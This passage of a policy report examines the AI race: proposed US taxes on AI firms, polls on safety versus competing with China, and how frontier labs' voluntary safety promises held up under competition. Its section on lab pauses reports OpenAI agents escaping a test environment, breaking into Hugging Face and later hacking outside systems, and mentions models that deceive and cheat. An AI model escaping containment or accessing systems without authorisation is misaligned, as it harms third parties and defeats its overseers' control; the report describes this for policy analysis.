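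These warnings combine several kinds of loss. If an American lab builds a data centre in Brazil instead of at home, the United States loses construction work and local tax revenue, and may have less control over the chips. But the lab can still own the model, employ its researchers in California and compete with Chinese labs. The United States would lose more if researchers or whole companies moved abroad, or if a tax left American labs with less money for computing than their Chinese rivals.

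### One company under three taxes

Suppose an American AI company sells $200 a year to American customers and $200 to foreign ones, and makes $100 of profit in each market. It spends $100 a year on computing, all of which it can do in a data centre in either the United States or another country. Its investors need half of its $200 profit as a normal return. A foreign rival has the same sales, costs and profits, but its data centre is outside the United States.

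Each tax in the table would cost the American company $20 if the company did not change its behavior. The compute tax is 20% of the $100 the company spends on computing in the United States. The token tax is 10% of its $200 of sales to American customers. The windfall tax is 20% of its $100 of worldwide profit above a normal return. Only American companies pay the windfall tax.

| Tax | American company, data centre at home | American company, data centre abroad | Foreign rival |
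|---|---|---|---|
| 20% compute tax | $20 | $0 | $0 |
| 10% token tax where the customer is | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| 20% tax on profit above a normal return | $20 | $20 | $0 |

The competitiveness objection is valid for the compute tax. The company can avoid the tax completely by using a foreign data centre, and will do so if that adds less than $20 a year to its other costs. If it stays, it has higher costs than its rival in both markets.

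The company can escape the token tax only by giving up its American customers, which would mean losing $100 of profit to save $20 in tax. Its rival pays the same tax on sales to Americans, and neither pays it on sales to foreigners, so the rival gains no advantage in either market. The tax may still shrink the American market for both if they pass it on to customers.

The windfall tax does not depend on where the data centre is, but the company might escape it by moving its headquarters. If the law covered only profits reported in the United States, the company could also report its foreign profit elsewhere, which would cut the tax to $10 after allowing for half of the normal return on each market. The rival pays nothing, but the American company does not have to raise its prices to cover the tax, because the tax does not add to the cost of any individual sale. The company does have $20 less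 to invest, which could matter in a race in which labs spend as much money as they can raise.

Small changes in a law can reverse these results. A 10% token tax on American providers, wherever their customers are, would cost the company $40 and its rival nothing. Critics who call a token tax a subsidy for foreign AI have this version in mind. A compute tax that also covered foreign computing used to serve American customers would be much harder to avoid, but also harder to enforce.

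Like the compute tax, most of the bills in Congress, those from Warner, Wyden and Salinas, target data centres in the United States. Whether such taxes drive data centres abroad depends partly on their rates. A 100-megawatt AI data centre costs billions of dollars to build and equip, so an electricity tax of $8.8 million a year is unlikely by itself to send one abroad. Firms could not avoid Sanders's share tax by moving a data centre, and the tax would not raise the cost of future sales. But investors who feared a second seizure of shares might put their money into foreign rivals.

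### Replies to the objection

Wamhoff and colleagues propose a top-up tax, like those behind the global minimum tax, to stop companies from gaining by moving profits to tax havens. They would also tax wealthy investors' gains each year, even on unsold shares. An American shareholder would owe that tax wherever the AI company put its servers, so the tax would give the company no direct reason to move them. It could still make investors less willing to fund risky labs, and it would not apply to many foreign shareholders.

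Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute warns, like ITIF, that blocking data centres would send them overseas. He also predicts that companies would still build them in the United States without subsidies, because demand for AI and other internet services is so high. He would abolish the subsidies first. These views are consistent if a ban has a very different effect from a modest loss of tax breaks, but they are hard to reconcile with the Tax Foundation's fear that even a slower write-off would drive investment away.

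Academic supporters of AI taxes mostly answer the objection by changing what the government taxes. Faivre and Cen think that companies could avoid an electricity tax by moving their computing elsewhere, unless other governments adopted one too, and that consumption is harder to move. Irwin and colleagues recommend exempting small firms and waiting until AI profits are very large. They also acknowledge that the United States or China could put pressure on a smaller country that taxed tokens, as the United States has done over digital services taxes. They suggest that smaller countries act together.

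In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) tested the relocation argument in a simulated economy resembling Britain, which buys much of its AI from foreign companies. A tax on AI revenue earned in the country raised about 3.7% of national output whether all or only a fifth of the computing took place there. As Wossnig notes, this follows almost directly from the design, because the tax does not depend on where the servers are.

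Revenue fell more when the foreign owner could easily shift its profits elsewhere on paper. Two taxes on AI income then raised 5.3% of output, down from 7.6%. In another test, the owner offered less AI as taxes rose. Revenue kept increasing with the tax rate, but output fell to about 78% of its untaxed level. The size of that fall is only illustrative, because Wossnig had to limit how strongly the model amplified the losses.

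No study appears to have estimated how much a tax would change where companies develop AI. Wossnig based the simulated responses to tax on research into ordinary investment and profit shifting, because the AI market has "no tax-variation history to estimate from". Irwin and colleagues cite research showing that tax rates influence where inventors choose to live, but that research covers personal income taxes. ITIF and the Tax Foundation give reasons to expect investment to leave, but don't estimate how much would leave at a given tax rate. Their opponents have no estimate showing that it would stay. Virginia's electricity tax may eventually provide some evidence, but only about where companies put data centres within the United States.

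### What the labs' leaders have proposed

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has supported taxing his own industry. Wossnig reports that Amodei has suggested a 3% charge on revenue from the use of AI models. In January, Amodei argued that extreme inequality would justify "a more robust tax policy", and warned billionaires that if they opposed a good version they would get "a bad version designed by a mob". In June, he proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that taxes on relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax could finance long-term income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour on a large scale.

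OpenAI published a policy paper in April suggesting higher taxes on capital gains and company profits, or new taxes related to automated labour. It also revived an older proposal by its chief executive, Sam Altman, for an American Equity Fund that would give the public a share of the gains from AI. Bunn and Muresianu report that Altman and the investor Vinod Khosla have also called for drastic tax cuts for workers.

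Established technology companies have been less supportive. Bloomberg Tax's *Directors Say Talks to Tax Artificial Intelligence Are Premature* (2026) quotes Microsoft's head of tax, Daniel Goff, as saying that "we haven't actually had special taxes for efficiency", with tractors and bulldozers as his examples. Microsoft already makes large profits and builds data centres, so several of the proposals would cost it money immediately, whereas a lab without profits can support a higher profits tax at little present cost. Amodei's revenue charge is a more meaningful offer, because Anthropic would owe it even while losing money.

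A 3% charge on every lab, like other rules that apply to all of them, would leave their relative positions much the same. But the labs' leaders have not made a tax their main request to Congress, and Anthropic's proposals on testing models are more detailed than its proposals on tax.

### How far the proposals had got

| Proposal | What it would tax or change | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
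| Sanders, S. 4825 | Half the shares of the largest AI companies, once | Introduced in June |
| Warner, S. 5054 | Bonus depreciation for data centres | Introduced in July |
| Casar, H.R. 10044 | Tokens, at a rate linked to unemployment | Introduced in August |
| Salinas, H.R. 10102 | Data centres' electricity | Introduced in August |
| Wyden | Data centre operators; several tax breaks | White paper in August, draft text in October |
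| Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Contributions from AI companies | Outline without a rate |
| Compute tax and windfall profits tax | Computing power; profit above a normal return | Not among the main federal bills |

The bills' failure so far is weak evidence that the AI race prevents taxes on AI firms, because all of them are less than seven months old and their main sponsors were in the minority. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

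Doubt about job losses is another reason for delay. Altman said in May that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely. Andrew Lautz, then at the Bipartisan Policy Center, told Fulton that widespread difficulty in finding entry-level jobs could increase support for a tax. ITIF argues that growth would protect revenue even if workers received a smaller share of income. It calculates that labour's share, now about 57%, would have to fall by 5 percentage points in one year before tax revenue declined.

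The leading labs also have little profit to tax. Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are very profitable, and together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. The race may contribute to the labs' losses, since they spend heavily on computing to keep up with one another. Competition can also keep future profits down. In Wossnig's simulation, cheap rival models eliminate the extra profits that a government hoped to tax.

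Legislators have trouble defining AI, too. Faivre and Cen ask whether a company that adapts another firm's model counts as a developer, and whether the electricity behind an ordinary web search counts as AI use if the results later help to train a model. Wamhoff and colleagues give the example of a law firm that uses AI and hires fewer new lawyers without dismissing anyone. A tax on replacing workers might miss that firm, as well as a new firm that used AI from the start instead of hiring workers. Electricity and total sales are easier to measure, but a tax on either would also fall on a good deal of activity unrelated to AI.

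Many Republicans would oppose a new tax even if there were no AI race. Kumar said he was "not hearing anything" from them in favour of an AI tax. However, Senator Josh Hawley called the effort to tax AI companies "not bad", and Kumar sees Hawley and Senator Bernie Moreno as more open to raising corporate taxes in general.

Democrats may find a tax easier to pass through the Senate than a safety law. Faivre and Cen note that budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass tax bills by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Wyden is also in line to chair the Finance Committee. But Trump could still veto such a bill, and he has said that welcoming data centres will bring "far lower taxes".

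## What voters and experts say about racing, rules and taxes

When pollsters in 2025 and 2026 asked Americans to choose between safety rules and staying ahead of China, most chose the rules. That casts doubt on the competitiveness objection, which depends on somebody, most obviously voters, blaming politicians if their country falls behind.

### Safety or the lead over China

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes two surveys by the polling firm Change Research. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) covers a Fox News poll, and POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) focuses on people who voted for Trump in 2024.

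| Poll | Respondents | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, March 2025 | 2,299 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if they make American companies less competitive globally | Majorities in both parties for stricter rules |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
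| Change Research, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if China may take the lead | Majority for stricter rules; more Republicans for than against |
| POLITICO, May 2026 | Trump voters | Safe and well-regulated AI, even if China develops faster, or the fastest development to beat China, even with fewer safeguards | Supporters of Trump's MAGA movement 42% to 42%; 54% of other Trump voters for safety |

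The Fox News question is the easiest of these to answer because it includes no downside to being careful. POLITICO's question includes a downside for each option and produced the closest result, though only among Trump voters.

Even the harder questions don't specify how much ground the United States would lose to China. Someone who would let China gain three months might refuse to let it gain three years. Others may think the United States has no lead left to lose. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and 12% thought the United States was.

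People who choose safety may still care about the race. Gallup found in 2025 that 79% of Americans thought it important for their country to have more advanced AI than other countries. Pew Research Center found a similar total of 77%, with 43% saying that leading the world in AI was extremely or very important and 34% calling it somewhat important.

When people rate several goals separately, competing with China ranks fairly low. In an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In the same poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too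 fast*).

In that poll, 76% of Democrats said "too fast", compared with 54% of Republicans. YouGov (2026) had found a much smaller gap around the start of June, 71% to 66%. Trump rejected a slowdown in the time between the two polls, and some Republicans may have followed him, but differences in the pollsters' methods could also explain the wider gap.

Support for regulation extends beyond the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared seven countries and found support highest in China, Britain and the United States, and lowest, though still substantial, in India and South Africa. When respondents chose between packages of rules with randomly varied features, they tended to prefer safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. This suggests that many would like to regulate AI without leaving rivals free to race.

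### How wording moves the answer

The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours safety rules, asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight in eight ways for its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Support ranged from 59% for testing leading models for threats to national security to 78% for mandatory standards. The institute asked about testing as a single proposal, but had voters choose between mandatory standards and no regulation, which only 8% picked.

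Two questions about data centres show the effect more clearly. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters preferred to ban the centre. Support for the identically worded ban fell to 38% when the alternative came with safety standards and job protections.

Groups with opposite aims can both find majority support in polls on pre-emption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. Only 16% of voters polled by the AI Policy Institute would bar states from regulating AI. Yet in a poll of 1,978 registered voters by TechNet (2025), a trade group for technology companies, 69% said a single national standard was important so that start-ups could compete with bigger firms. TechNet's question included a reason for a national standard but no mention of the state laws it might replace.

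The two results may reflect much the same opinion. Half of the institute's respondents would let states regulate only until Congress passes a law, and another 16% would stop the states now, so 66% might accept a national standard. Most of them seem to reject the 2025 moratorium's approach of blocking state laws without replacing them.

People also support the race argument more when nobody mentions its downsides. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed about 6,200 people for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that opposes pre-emption. They showed respondents a statement by David Sacks, without his name, that America should "do everything we can to help our companies win", including by removing red tape. More people agreed (35%) than disagreed (21%).

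### Do messages about China change minds?

Comparisons between polls mix different samples and dates. A survey experiment avoids this by giving randomly chosen groups different messages and then asking them all the same questions.

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, ran an early experiment of this kind with 2,000 American adults. All of them first read that an AI arms race between the two countries was beginning. One group read nothing more, and three others each read a short news article:

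- A national security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed to the good of all humanity.

Respondents then rated their agreement with two statements: that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China even if it lost some advantages. The article about staying ahead had no clear effect on either answer. The only message with a clear effect was Musk's warning, which reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. Many people saw no conflict between the two policies, and answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

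This is weak evidence that talk of a race doesn't change people's opinions, because even the group that wasn't given an article had just read about an arms race. Zhang and Dafoe also asked about military spending and cooperation, not about regulating or taxing companies, and they didn't report the effects by party.

Research on antitrust law addresses the competitiveness objection more directly. Experimenters told some Americans that their government frequently enforces antitrust laws against foreign firms. This made highly nationalistic people more supportive of stricter laws and people who were not nationalistic less supportive. A message about foreign competition can therefore increase support for a rule if people think the rule will bind foreigners. A requirement to test every model sold in the United States might gain support this way, since it would apply to Chinese models too.

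Toscano and Stone tested how taking a position on AI affects support for a candidate. They told each respondent about a Democratic or Republican candidate with one of three policies, chosen at random, and asked whether it made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Supporting a policy to make AI companies liable for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Republican-leaning voters nationally were roughly neutral about candidates who wanted to limit state AI laws, but those in Michigan and Louisiana strongly disliked them. However, people are poor at predicting what would change their vote, and none of the three policies mentioned China.

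### Taxes and fines

In a small pilot experiment reported in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu described a new technology to 199 Americans, varying at random whether it came from abroad and, if so, from a friendly country or a competitor. They measured support for redistribution, including corporate taxation and help for the unemployed. Support was 0.04 standard deviations higher when the country was friendly, but the margin of error was about 0.27, so the pilot was too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

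Polls on penalties are a poor guide to what voters think about taxes. In Toscano and Stone's survey, 70% of voters wanted major penalties for a company whose AI gave instructions to a terrorist. But a fine punishes a company for causing harm, whereas most of the taxes proposed in Congress would fall on companies regardless of how careful they are. The wording of questions would probably affect support for taxes at least as much as support for rules. A question about Sanders's fund could mention a payment of $1,000 to every American, while a question about a token tax could mention higher prices for chatbot subscriptions.

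### How experts rate the danger of racing

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks over the five years to late 2030. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning a race that makes developers or states more likely to release unsafe systems. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts rated its severity 3.49 out of 5, level at the top of the list with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe. Catastrophes included any loss of more than $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause, so this figure isn't comparable with estimates of the chance of human extinction or loss of control.

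The experts thought that practical, cost-effective safeguards would cut the chance of a catastrophe from racing by more than half, to 7%. They expected smaller cuts, of a little over 40%, for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, so they seem to consider racing easier to remedy. But the survey did not define the safeguards, so each expert may have imagined different ones, and the figures do not estimate the effect of any particular law.

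The high ranking also depends on who was asked. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew well. When all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics ranked outside the top five, and weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%. People who study racing may understand its dangers better than others, or they may have chosen the subject because it already worried them.

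The experts held developers of general-purpose models, governments, regulators and standards bodies most responsible for dealing with nearly all the risks. They rated AI users and the wider public as the most vulnerable but gave them little responsibility. They rated developers as only moderately to highly vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues infer that voluntary restraint will not be enough, because a developer that slows down bears the losses while others get most of the benefit. The same problem arises in Gan's model, but it is milder there because the model includes only the labs' losses.

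### Why a majority may not get a law

Legislators can safely ignore what a majority wants on an issue if the issue doesn't affect how those people vote. In Balara (2026), *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 77% of voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. But people readily call a problem urgent when a pollster brings it up. NetChoice's *February 2025 National Survey* (2025), paid for by a technology trade group, asked voters to choose the country's biggest issue from a list that didn't include AI. The cost of living came first with 24%, and under 1% chose antitrust and the regulation of large corporations.

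AI has since become a bigger electoral issue. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll from November 2026 in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The question combined the two subjects, so that majority includes people angry about their electricity bills as well as people worried about losing control of AI.

The research firm Engagious tested messages about AI on conservative and liberal focus groups. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends that campaigners start with jobs, data centres and harm to children before moving on to rogue agents and catastrophes. Legislators could respond to the first group of worries with child-safety laws and limits on data centres without regulating frontier models.

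Voters who care about AI may not know which party to reward. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither, according to Labow. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 24% answered "about the same", more than on any other policy it tested.

Companies, by contrast, follow AI policy closely and can press their case between elections. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration in 2025 and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The law can depart far from public opinion, as it has on tax. For two decades most Americans have told pollsters that corporations pay too little tax, yet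 in 2017 Congress cut the main corporate rate from 35% to 21%, partly to make the country more competitive.

Legislators may also misjudge what voters want. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron found that state politicians in both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they were. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes later found similar mistakes among senior congressional staff, especially those who had more contact with business groups. Neither study covered AI, but legislators who hear about it mainly from companies could easily overestimate how many voters want to race.

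In surveys of American local policymakers in 2022 and 2023, a majority supported government oversight of AI, though many felt they knew too little to make decisions about it. These officials do not decide national policy, and they answered before most of the current argument about China took place.

The voters who matter most to a legislator may also differ from the national majority. Pew Research Center found that 54% of Republicans and 56% of people aged 65 or over thought American leadership in AI was extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats and 26% of people under 30. Older people vote at higher rates, especially in primaries. A Republican facing a primary challenge therefore has more reason than a Democrat to fear an advertisement accusing them of helping China, even if most Americans would choose the safety rules.

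## What AI labs have promised and done under competition

American frontier labs have worked mostly under limits they set themselves, because Congress has passed no safety law for their models. Since 2023 they have promised to test models, publish safety plans and, in some circumstances, stop. A promise to stop is easy for a lab to keep until it has a dangerous model and a close rival, so the events of 2026 are better evidence than the promises of whether labs will keep to voluntary limits when they face competition.

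### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, with no penalty for breaking them. They agreed to test their models internally and externally before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. Nine more companies signed over the next year.

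Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They divided the commitments into specific actions and gave each company points for the actions it had publicly shown it was taking. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

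These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would get no points. The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments, or whether competition caused the failures. The labs competing most closely had some of the better scores.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made a stronger promise to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 that defined which risks were intolerable. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company sets its own threshold, so it could weaken the promise by choosing a lenient one. Most of the leading American labs published frameworks. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft by February, missed its own May deadline for finishing it, and published the final version in August.

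Promises with a number or a date are easier to check. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published a safety report on it only about three weeks later, and 60 British legislators accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitment.

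The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days, and that people familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. The report describes the kind of race to the bottom that Askell and colleagues feared, but its sources are unnamed, and faster tests are not always worse.

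### Promises that depend on rivals

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

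Other labs have similar clauses. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent ones, though it would then press the US government to act. Google's framework makes some of its measures depend on whether other developers adopt them too.

The usual argument for such clauses is that one lab's caution achieves little once a rival has released something just as dangerous. This argument is stronger for misuse than for accidents. Suppose that releasing a model without safeguards carries a 10% chance of disaster. If the disaster would come from a criminal who could use either lab's model, a second unsafe release adds almost nothing to the risk. If it would come from a lab losing control of its own system, the two labs' independent 10% risks combine to 19%, so the second release adds 9 percentage points.

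In a stag hunt, a lab can also give its rivals a reason to hold back by promising to hold back for as long as they do. But the lab itself decides whether a rival has broken that condition, and it has an interest in finding that one has.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. It had made that promise in its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023. In version 3, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company promised instead to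 publish regular risk reports, and to delay development if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

Labs rarely say so plainly that competition changed a safety promise. Anthropic also said that tests could not clearly establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that the federal government had turned its attention to competitiveness. The race between countries had thus made a common rule less likely, and Anthropic, which had hoped for one, loosened its own promise. It may also have had a less flattering motive, since the old promise might soon have forced it to stop.

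### Delays that had a price

Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and started a race. By the time Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023, ChatGPT was already famous. Anthropic's outcome was close to the payoff of 0 for a lab that holds back alone, although a small start-up might have struggled to serve millions of users even if it had released its chatbot first.

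In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a much more valuable product, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations that could use it to repair important software. It judged that the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a general release would help attackers. The restriction lasted about nine weeks. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some risky requests to a weaker model.

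The research group Epoch AI concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. That lead made a nine-week wait less risky for Anthropic than for a lab with a rival just behind it. A limited release also brought publicity and reduced demand for scarce computing power. A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its own model for security work, only to users it had vetted. OpenAI had set up its vetting scheme two months earlier, so this may not have been a race to the top, although it looks like one.

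OpenAI has paused development after accidents. In July, its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company responded by pausing parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI later disclosed that in September it had suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese article relaying TechCrunch, reports that the suspension followed a series of security incidents, including one that exposed users' images and others that involved unauthorised access to government websites.

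A company that has just caused damage has many reasons to stop, including lawsuits, nervous customers and the need to find the fault, so OpenAI's pause is weaker evidence of voluntary restraint than a delay before anything had gone wrong. OpenAI also kept launching products. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes how the company presented a new personal assistant and other tools for more independent AI on 29 September. The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI slowed down only after the accidents, despite the earlier warnings.

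Anthropic delayed again in November, postponing pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Dario Amodei wrote that the company wanted better alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) and better protection for the model's weights. He said no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision, in a passage that *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes in full. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 staff to safety work.

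Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If a lab leads by three months, a six-week delay gives up nearly half of its lead. Rivals kept releasing models. According to the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, on 18 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month.

The delay hurt Anthropic less in the short term than this suggests, because it had released a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, in November. The delay affects a successor that customers have not seen. Better security also protects the company's most valuable property, and outsiders can't check when training would otherwise have begun. Still, in November Anthropic held back a model until its safeguards were stronger, which is roughly what it had stopped promising to do in February. It was at or near the front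 of the race at the time, and it had said in its revised policy that it might delay a model in that position.

### Amodei's case for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on Saturday 12 September, Amodei argued that the whole industry should slow down. Leaders of other large AI companies soon backed the idea, according to Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026). By 11 September, Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026).

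Two developments had changed Amodei's mind about speed. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. He thought this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other was the Hugging Face break-in. It did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He argued that every lab should act as if the incident had happened to it.

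Amodei's version of pacing requires outside evaluators to confirm that each lab has taken enough time to make its models safe. The plan has three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of continuous access that employees have, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help.
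3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones of the time. Today's models can deceive, cheat and act on their own, so researchers can now study these behaviors. He believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

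His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), explains how he expects one company to influence the rest. Other labs can copy its published safety techniques, and its risk reports help the public judge the whole industry. Its good practices also attract researchers. He writes that once a few recruits have mentioned such a practice to the companies they turned down, those companies "almost without fail" take more interest in it. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

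Some of the record fits this account. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google published its own framework in May 2024. But governments were also pressing for such plans, and the clauses about careless rivals spread among the same companies. The evidence about recruits comes from Amodei, who has an interest in believing that his company improves the others.

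He acknowledges that leading gives a lab more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the field. This makes the race to the top hard to tell apart from an ordinary race. Anthropic would want the best model in either case, so only its conduct when safety and speed conflict can distinguish the two.

The second essay also outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Anthropic has begun to apply some of this to itself. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). This gives testers some chance to find a fault before it can spread to later models. The wait is much shorter than the six-week delay, though a lab that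 went through many generations a year would face it each time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes Amodei for asserting without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This matters for the proposed law because a legislator who doubted that the safety problem could be solved in a year or two would want a stricter limit than pacing.

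### OpenAI's proposal for a ceiling

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to raise the limit as confidence in safety measures grows. Labs would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI wants shared standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind, which is the problem described by the prisoner's dilemma.

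If labs are to agree on a limit to how capable their models can be, they need a common way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, one token at a time, and lower is better. If a model gives a text of *N* tokens a total probability *P*, its perplexity is *P*^(−1/*N*). A perplexity of 9 means that the model does as well, on average, as a guess among nine equally likely tokens. Labs could agree not to train a model below a certain perplexity until it had met a safety standard.

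Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare across labs. One reason is that labs divide text into tokens differently. One model might split a passage into 100 tokens and have a perplexity of 9. Another that gives the whole passage the same probability but splits it into 200 tokens would have a perplexity of 3, although it predicts the passage no better. Measuring per letter would solve this problem, but perplexity also doesn't capture what a model gains by reasoning for longer before it answers. A lab could also report a flattering figure that outsiders can't check. 凤凰网 notes that OpenAI's measurements come from internal code that outsiders can't see.

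Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has been blunter than the company about the danger. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to continue at full speed for much longer. He also hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared standards exist. Altman has presented employees with three pacing proposals that the industry has discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find pacing difficult, and getting every frontier developer to agree on a method even harder.

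### Would a slowdown help China?

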